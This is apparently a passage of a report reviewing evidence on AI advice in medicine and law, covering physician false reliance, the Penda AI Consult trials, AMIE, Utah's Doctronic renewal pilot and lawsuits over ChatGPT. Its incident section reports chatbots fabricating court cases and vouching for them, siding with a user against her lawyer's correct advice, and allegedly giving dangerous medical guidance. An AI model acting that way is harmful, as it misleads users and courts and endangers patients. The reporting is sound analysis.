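Anthropic's usage policy and the plans of many hospitals and law firms depend on a qualified person catching the model's mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often physicians catch such mistakes. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer and sources given by an AI assistant built on Llama 4 Scout. They judged whether the sources supported the assistant's answer and could change their own.

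Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the average hides two opposite effects. The study's counts, rearranged by whether the assistant was right, look like this:

| Assistant's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| **All** | **736** | **521 (71%)** | **608 (83%)** |

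When the assistant was wrong, the physicians ended up with the right answer only a third of the time, and did worse than they had before seeing its advice. They also stuck to wrong answers in many cases where the assistant was right. The assistant alone would have scored 87.5%, so the physicians' review lowered its accuracy on these questions. This shows that a licensed reviewer won't necessarily provide a useful check. It isn't a good argument for removing reviewers, though, because a physician in a clinic can examine the patient, which an exam question doesn't allow.

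Sources made a large difference when a physician had the right answer and the assistant had the wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the assistant's sources supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 cases when at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the sources may not have caused the whole difference, since a physician who already found the wrong answer convincing was probably more inclined to see support for it.

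The Los Angeles students also had citations, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. A citation seems to help most when it settles the question, as a date on a page often does. A passage from a dermatology textbook can be accurate and still not apply to the patient. Even a date can mislead. Suppose the assistant quotes a complaint that dates the last payment to March 2020, which would put a lawsuit filed in January 2024 just within California's four-year limit. If a bank statement 30 pages later shows that the last payment was in October 2019, the suit was filed too late, but a reviewer who checks only the quotation will find it correct and approve the case.

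Experience helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the research, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The drop in accuracy depended on the reader:

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
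|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures trust in AI advice rather than the quality of any product. But the sequence resembles ordinary work, where a reviewer who has approved many good drafts in a row has good reason to read the next one quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice.

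Most of these experiments probably gave reviewers easier conditions than a real workplace would. The dermatologists wrote down their own answers before they saw the assistant's, whereas a doctor who reviews a draft starts with the model's answer and may never form her own. Answering first would protect against some errors but take longer. The Los Angeles students had ten minutes for each case, compared with four for court staff.

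Physicians can also err by ignoring good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an early randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Copying is also not inevitable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which physicians' notes showed no sign of copying.

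Human review without AI can also be poor. Worledge and colleagues checked a random sample of more than 90 requests for default judgment and found six with defects that should have blocked them. The court had granted all six. A hurried reviewer may therefore still do better with a model than without one, but the buyer has to test whether this is true.

### Selling to professionals and to the public

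*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. With so few raters, this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the Oxford study, where participants had trouble choosing among a model's suggestions.

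People may be more careful with their own health than with an imaginary patient's. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yun and Bickmore (2025), 30 of the 63 people who used chatbots for health information had followed the advice, a lower share than for search engines or health websites. But only 12 had checked it against another source, which means many of the others must have decided whether to trust it from the answer alone.

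A company that sells to the public therefore can't count on users to catch mistakes, and it should expect their questions to be incomplete. Its product has to ask for the missing information and give a plan that people can follow, and only an experiment with ordinary users can show whether it does.

For professional products, the useful figure is how often the buyer's own staff catch the model's errors. A hospital or law firm could measure this by inserting known mistakes into a sample of drafts. It should test junior staff especially closely, because GPT-4 helped the weakest law students most and wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most. These findings come from different fields and tools, but if the pattern is general, the employees who seem to benefit most from a model are also the least able to review its work.

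## Trials and pilots in live service

Trials in live service test a model in conditions like those of a working clinic, where a busy clinician may ignore its advice and the patient may recover or get worse whatever the clinician does. These trials can use process measures, which record how well people did the work, or outcome measures, which record what happened to the patient. Results on the two can differ, as they did for AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Researchers studied it twice in 2025 and found fewer errors and better notes, but no clear effect on whether patients got better.

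### How AI Consult works

Patients at Penda mostly see clinical officers, who train for about three years and treat everything from fevers to high blood pressure, often without a doctor to consult. When an officer finishes part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. Penda's instructions to the model include Kenyan treatment guidelines. A green tick means the model flagged no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red warning interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but doesn't have to change anything.

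One officer, Vyonne Njeri, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri told Michigan Public (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that she would otherwise have sent him home. She finds the advice helpful about half the time.

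### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits. (The two groups in their paper add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits.)

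Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March, visits with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in relative terms. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. So the tool prevented a treatment error in roughly one visit in 14, a large effect, but about half the visits with the tool still had a treatment error.

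The tool achieved much less in its first month, when treatment errors fell by only 4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians left red warnings unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20%. A hospital that switches on a similar tool without this kind of support may therefore see as little benefit as Penda did in the first month.

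The study's main weakness is that the physicians judged the notes rather than the care itself. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and their notes did become longer. A clinician who has always checked for a stiff neck but only now writes it down will seem to have improved. Better notes may explain part of the improvement but not all of it, since the physicians also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions. Another weakness is that when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

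OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) concludes that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor". The contrast between the first month and the later ones gives this some support, but OpenAI sells models and so has an interest in that conclusion. It also paid for the study, chose the physicians and helped with the analysis.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% answered, so even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret.

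### The randomised trial

A separate trial, with patients' recovery as its main measure, began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. This is a cluster-randomised trial, meaning that each officer's patients were assigned together as a cluster. Randomising individual patients would have worked badly, because officers would have used what they learned from the tool on patients assigned to care without it.

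The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the groups, decided which cases met this definition.

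| | Quality-improvement study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Compared | 39,849 visits | 9,347 patients |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Version of GPT-4o | August 2024 | May 2025 |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
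| Extra efforts to make clinicians use it | Coaching and rankings | None |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 without it, so the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues' main estimate, which adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers, is an odds ratio of 0.77. Because failures were rare, that means about 23% fewer failures with the tool.

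The two groups were split differently between the clinics, which probably explains much of the reversal. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients tend to recover more slowly whoever treats them, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. Adjustment is the right way to deal with this, but an estimate that changes direction when adjusted calls for some caution. Michigan Public reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures but notes that the decrease was not statistically significant.

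The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are roughly consistent with anything from 45% fewer failures to 8% more, or from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial makes it unlikely that AI Consult greatly improves recovery, but a modest benefit, no effect and a slight harm all remain possible.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was very optimistic for a tool whose advice clinicians can ignore. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

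The tool again did well on process measures. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times higher with AI Consult. The tool also seems cheap. Running the model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents, although the saving comes from an analysis that the researchers added afterwards and leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

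Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, which is a little too strong because the trial was too small to detect rare serious harm, as they acknowledge later in the paper. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died, and reviewers blamed none of these events on the tool. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice.

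### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whether or not they are treated correctly. A child with a virus, for example, will usually recover with or without an unnecessary antibiotic. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only around 4% of the patients who answered the phone still felt ill after eight days, so most of the errors did no harm that a patient would notice within a week.

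Suppose that AI Consult prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the 2025 figures imply, and that one such error in 50 (an invented figure) leads to treatment failure within two weeks. The tool would then prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients. In a trial of this size, that would mean about 87 failures instead of 94, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If Penda used the tool for all of its 400,000 annual visits, the same effect would prevent almost 600 failures a year. A trial of more than 9,000 people could therefore miss a worthwhile benefit.

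Clinicians also followed much of the advice only partly or not at all. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest, and the reviewers thought the officers' choice was justified in 28% of cases. The dermatologists who gave up right answers for a model's wrong ones had the opposite problem. Reviewers rated 4% of the red warnings as at least somewhat unsafe, so a clinic shouldn't require staff to follow every warning, but these officers would probably have done better by following more of them.

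Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. The boy with the heart defect might have seemed fine two weeks after Njeri sent him home, and the trial would then have recorded a success. Untreated high blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke. However, the trial found that officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it.

Patients' reports can make good care look like a failure. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who got only appropriate medicines sought more care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who got inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients who expected medicine and didn't get it went elsewhere. In the trial, unplanned care elsewhere counted as treatment failure only if the physicians judged that it was, which may have reduced this problem.

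The comparison group may also have been unusually good. Many of its officers had presumably taken part in the earlier study, and some would have used AI Consult for weeks before losing access to it for the trial. During that study, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before it warned them, and the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. If officers in the comparison group kept those habits, the trial understated the tool's effect, because some of the officers without it had already learned from it.

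None of this shows that AI Consult helps patients recover. The process results are a good reason to keep using a cheap tool that leaves decisions to clinicians, but not to let the model treat patients without a clinician, which neither study tested.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE does more of the clinician's work, interviewing patients by text and suggesting possible diagnoses. In earlier studies with actors trained to play patients, AMIE matched or beat primary care doctors on several measures. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested it with real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025.

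The researchers began with ten patients, then paused recruitment to read the transcripts and check that the supervision worked before continuing to 100. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment while a doctor watched the conversation by video link. The doctor had to step in if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to stop, or if AMIE said something that could cause harm. The patient then saw a clinician as usual, and the clinician received the transcript in advance.

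No supervisor had to stop a conversation, which is encouraging, but with 100 patients the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at lower risk than average, because clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Even so, supervisors spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once after AMIE had described a patient's past operation as a future one.

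AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top diagnosis was right in 56%. Other doctors, who didn't know which plans came from AMIE, rated its diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as the clinicians', but they found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value.

The comparison is not fully independent, because clinicians could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis. In 52 of the 98 cases analysed, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement. If AMIE suggested a strained muscle and the clinician agreed, AMIE could score as correct partly because its suggestion had influenced her. On the other hand, only the clinicians could examine the patients, which gave them an advantage.

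The team also switched models after 50 conversations, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Pro was responding too slowly on the hospital's research system. They expected little loss of quality, and they may have been right. But the 100 conversations provide only about 50 tests of each model, and if a model had no stops in 50 conversations, the upper limit on its true rate of stops is nearly 6%.

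The study was a careful start, and its results justify a larger study with the same supervision. They provide much less support for removing the supervisor, which a clinic would have to do to save any time. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients who talked to AMIE did better than they would have without it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah plans to eventually let an AI system renew some prescriptions without physician review. In January 2026 the state made a 12-month agreement with the start-up Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and the system then approves the renewal or refers them to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled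 substances. Each renewal costs $4, according to Medical Economics (2026).

The law would normally forbid Doctronic's AI system from renewing prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as it keeps to the contract. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Patients can still sue if the system harms them, and the state can end the agreement at any time, under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

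Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, summarises the contract's stages like this:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All others until the contract ends | 5–10% of cases each month |

Other accounts differ. Medical Economics reports that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. With 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients in total would average little more than one per drug. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be about 1%. Reviewing 250 decisions per class would give much better evidence about each kind of drug.

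The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" as well as reach the required number before it moves to the next phase. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

Doctronic's physicians reviewed the first five months of cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports the results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information about a case, a second reviewed it, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The physicians considered 31% of the system's refusals too cautious.

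The 97% figure uses a generous rule that counts a renewal as approved if either of two physicians approves it. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals, and about 22 of those would get neither physician's approval. In phase three, when physicians review only a tenth of cases, about 20 of the 22 would reach a pharmacy unreviewed. Most would probably do no harm, since the physicians had asked for more information and hadn't necessarily found a danger. But the reviewers work for Doctronic, and if they saw the system's recommendation before they decided, some of their agreement may be deference. The state has since begun an independent review.

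Patients' answers may also be insufficient. Some common blood pressure drugs can raise potassium to a dangerous level without causing symptoms, so doctors check it with a blood test. A man who feels well will truthfully report no side effects, and the only warning may be in his regular doctor's records. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to such records a condition of the pilot (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

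In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Officials refused, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable argument in April, but it won't apply once the pilot leaves phase one. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

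The state's account is more cautious than the company's. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that there had been no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit, because Doctronic will collect most outcome measures in later phases. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. Utah may therefore decide to reduce physician review before it knows much about whether patients take their medicines more reliably or stay healthier.

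The system may also change after physicians have checked it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-CEO, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients it now refuses needlessly, but the 91% and 97% figures apply to the stricter version. The agreement's reporting clause doesn't specifically require Doctronic to tell the state when it changes the underlying model.

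By October, Utah had expanded the experiment to include pilots by the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

### Evaluation lag

When the randomised trial of AI Consult was published in mid-2026, the version of GPT-4o it used was about a year old, and free ChatGPT users had GPT-5.5 Instant. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured how common such delays are, using "evaluation lag", the time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication. The Oxford experiment had a lag of about seven quarters.

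A collection of 11,628 records of medical research on language models, published between January 2023 and June 2026, included only 296 (2.5%) of "trial grade", meaning clinical trials or observational studies. Of those 296, 84 were randomised trials. Seven of the 678 records on AI agents in medicine, the category closest to Doctronic's system, were of trial grade.

The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the spring of 2026. Some increase was inevitable, because a model that gets no new versions becomes three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of models as in 2023, the lag would have reached nearly 11 quarters. They moved to newer models, but only fast enough to offset 56% of the ageing.

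Randomised trials tested models about 14 months older than those in most other kinds of study. Bin Tareaf and colleagues think the choice of model explains this more than the length of trials does. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested model families that their developers no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review). Among studies of families still getting updates, trials lagged no further behind than other research.

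This would be good news, since researchers can choose a newer model more easily than they can shorten a trial, but the evidence for it is weak. The last comparison rests on 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues would also count a team that started a two-year trial with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 as having chosen an old model, although the model was current then and went out of date because the trial was long.

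Their method also makes it hard to see delays among the newer families. If a paper names GPT-4, they measure from the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, even if the researchers used one from two years earlier, so a slow trial can appear up to date. They also group papers that mention only "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, although some of those studies may have used a newer model. This grouping probably affects randomised trials more than most research, because only half of those trials specified which version they tested.

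The lag itself is harder to dispute, and the researchers' advice is sensible whatever causes it. They suggest that a trial should either commit to the newest model available at registration or treat the model as a replaceable part. Penda built AI Consult so that it could switch models easily. But if a team replaces the model during a trial, as happened with AMIE, the result averages over different models, and a serious fault in one of them may be hard to see.

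A trial of an older model can still be useful. Clinicians ignored most red warnings until Penda coached them. This probably has little to do with GPT-4o, so a hospital that installs a newer model should expect something similar. The share of unsafe warnings is much more likely to have changed.

### Law and finance

Anthropic cited no controlled trial in live service when it launched its legal and financial products. The closest evidence was AIG's report of faster reviews and more accurate data. Those figures come from real work, but they compare AIG's performance before and after adoption, so other changes may have contributed. They also measure only the review process, so they don't show whether AIG priced its policies better or treated its customers more fairly.

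The Los Angeles experiment on debt cases came closer to a live trial of AI in law. It used real court files, but no debtor's case depended on what the law students decided. The court could make it a live trial by giving the assistant to a random half of its staff and having lawyers recheck a sample of judgments from both groups. A wrong judgment can cost someone part of their wages, so the rate of wrong judgments, though still a process measure, would be much closer to actual harm than the quality of a clinic's notes.

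Personal financial advice would be harder to test. Someone who follows a model's pension advice at 40 may not know for 25 years whether it was good, and stock market movements could easily hide its effect. A bank could still randomise which customers get the model, then compare the two groups on the fees they pay, the debts they run up and whether they keep enough emergency savings. It could have those results within a year or two, though by then it would probably be using a different model.

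## Incidents, lawsuits and court records

Trials of AI models in live use are rare outside medicine, so much of what the public knows about harm from AI advice comes from hospitals, courts and people who sue. These records describe decisions that had real consequences, but their reliability varies widely. When a judge looks up a cited case and finds that it doesn't exist, there is little room for doubt. A legal complaint is less reliable because it gives one side's account and is written to win the case.

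### The bromide case

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood test showed a very high chloride reading, although he had spent three months trying to cut chloride out of his diet. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and replaced it with sodium bromide bought online. The hospital's chloride test gives falsely high readings when blood contains a lot of bromide. A more specific test put his bromide level at 1,700 milligrams per litre, over 200 times the top of the normal range.

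Too much bromide can cause psychosis. The man began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He recovered over three weeks with fluids and an antipsychotic drug.

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) report in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* that a man replaced the chloride in his diet with bromide after reading on ChatGPT that this substitution was possible. They never saw the conversation, but inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They think the answer was probably about another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. It also didn't ask why they wanted to know, which they presume a medical professional would do.

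The poisoning is therefore certain, but ChatGPT's part in it rests on the patient's own account. The doctors' query makes that account more believable, though they couldn't reproduce what he typed. He had studied nutrition, already kept a very restrictive diet and designed the experiment himself, so a search engine might have led him to do the same thing. If the doctors' guess is right, the failure resembles the case of the man with toothache, who read a sentence about paracetamol that was correct but dangerous for him.

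When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms that say the company doesn't intend its services for diagnosis or treatment. That is a weak answer here, because a man choosing a salt substitute may not think he is treating anything.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over a pulmonary embolism. He says he asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about worsening symptoms for months, and that it talked him out of going to hospital, partly by appealing to his faith, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. The embolism nearly killed him weeks later. He accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of failing to safeguard people who ask about their health, according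 to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor, which is true but doesn't settle whether the advice was careless. A court would have to decide what ChatGPT told him and whether he would otherwise have gone to hospital. The chat logs, which were not available in the bromide case, should show what ChatGPT said, but they are much less help in deciding what he would otherwise have done.

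The Next Web describes the suit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, though a student's family had made a similar claim about drugs in May. At least four such suits were reported in 2026:

| Reported | Person | Allegation against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| May | Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose | Recommended mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant drug, and suggested he could add Benadryl |
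| July | Scott Winters | Talked him out of seeking care before a pulmonary embolism |
| September | A man with mental health problems | Gave unlicensed treatment advice that led to a crisis |
| October | A woman with epilepsy who died | Designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure drug |

The details of Nelson's case come from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Those of the last two cases come from CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. All these details are allegations, not findings.

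The epilepsy claim, if accurate, describes the kind of advice that OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies would bar a start-up from giving without a professional's involvement. Reducing an anti-seizure drug too fast can cause fatal seizures, so doctors plan the reduction around the patient's history and watch for problems.

OpenAI answered the Nelson suit by saying that he had used "an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available", as Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports. The company added that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that it has kept strengthening the safeguards. Lawsuits, like evaluations, lag behind the models they concern, and a jury will hear this one long after the model was withdrawn. The withdrawal matters to anyone judging today's ChatGPT, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI was careful enough when it offered the earlier version.

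### Fabricated citations in court

The best-documented failure is in law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart, and his lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and fined the lawyers $5,000.

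Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar cases from around the world. It had passed 2,000 decisions by 17 November 2026, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Charlotin had listed 1,352 in April. Most involve people representing themselves. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026).

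Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He makes a few exceptions for AI use that was alleged but never confirmed. The database is therefore much stronger evidence than a list of opponents' accusations, but it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them.

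Courts can punish lawyers fairly easily. They can fine them, and they can also report them to their licensing bodies, as a federal appeals court did in *Park v. Kim* in 2024. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that citing fake cases could amount to contempt of court. A person without a lawyer has no licence to lose and often can't pay a fine. A judge can strike out the person's filing or order the person to pay the other side's costs, but by then the other side has already spent the money.

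Lawyers appear to use these tools often. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, had used AI at work. If use is that common, the smaller number of cases involving lawyers is some evidence that their checks catch many fabrications. But lawyers also use AI for plenty of internal work that no judge sees.

Fabricated citations are also unusually easy to catch, since anyone with a legal database can look them up and the opposing lawyer has good reason to. Hicks warns of arguments that "quietly hurt the client". For example, a model might rely on a real case but miss a better defence, and the client could lose without anyone suspecting the model.

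### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT had done for Graciela Dela Torre, who had claimed disability benefits from the insurer for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. She had sued Nippon when it stopped paying, and in January 2024 she accepted a settlement and gave up all further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her it couldn't be done.

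Nippon Life (2026) alleges in its complaint that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. A judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had started a second lawsuit, and she later added Nippon to it. By Nippon's count, she made nearly 90 filings in the two cases.

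Court records document the settlement, the failed motion and the filings, but ChatGPT's role is partly inferred. Dela Torre very probably used it, since she has described it in court papers as a tool for people like her. Nippon attributes all of the filings to ChatGPT because of their style, including a scales-of-justice icon that also appears in ChatGPT's answers. It is much harder to show how much of the campaign was due to ChatGPT rather than her own anger.

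One filing cited a 2013 federal decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, which Nippon could not find. ChatGPT produced a summary of it when Nippon asked. The Illinois Supreme Court decided an arbitration case of that name in 2011, so ChatGPT may have attached a false court, date and ruling to a real name. A quick search is less likely to expose a citation like that than a wholly invented one.

Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break her settlement, helped her abuse the court process, and practised law in Illinois without a licence. It is seeking $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in the state.

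OpenAI first told Reuters that Nippon Life's complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever" (So (2026), *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*). In May it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a person and has no "legal knowledge or skill" to use (The Law Reporters (2026), *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*). OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and that it was the court's job to judge her arguments.

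Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, argues that OpenAI takes inconsistent positions when it praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice and then describes it as a program that predicts words. The positions are less contradictory than Kalish suggests, since a legal textbook is also useful without having intentions. Unlike a textbook, however, ChatGPT can read a letter from a user's lawyer and tell the user that the lawyer is manipulating them.

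Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool under product liability law, and that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. The second point seems weak, because software that scans millions of conversations for abuse doesn't make anyone at OpenAI aware of one woman's settlement. Nippon may also have chosen the wrong law. Kalish points out that Nippon sued under a nineteenth-century statute written for unlicensed individuals rather than a 1917 act that bars corporations from providing legal services. OpenAI could therefore win without the court deciding whether a company may offer legal advice through a chatbot. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

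Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying failure was in ChatGPT's design, not hallucination. This seems right, because Dela Torre would have lost even if every citation had been genuine. She had signed away her claims, as her lawyer had told her. A test for invented cases would miss this problem, so a better test would check whether the model sides with an upset client against correct advice. Barring ChatGPT from legal work in Illinois would prevent such episodes, but it would also take help away from tenants who have a good defence but no lawyer.

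### Why financial losses leave little trace

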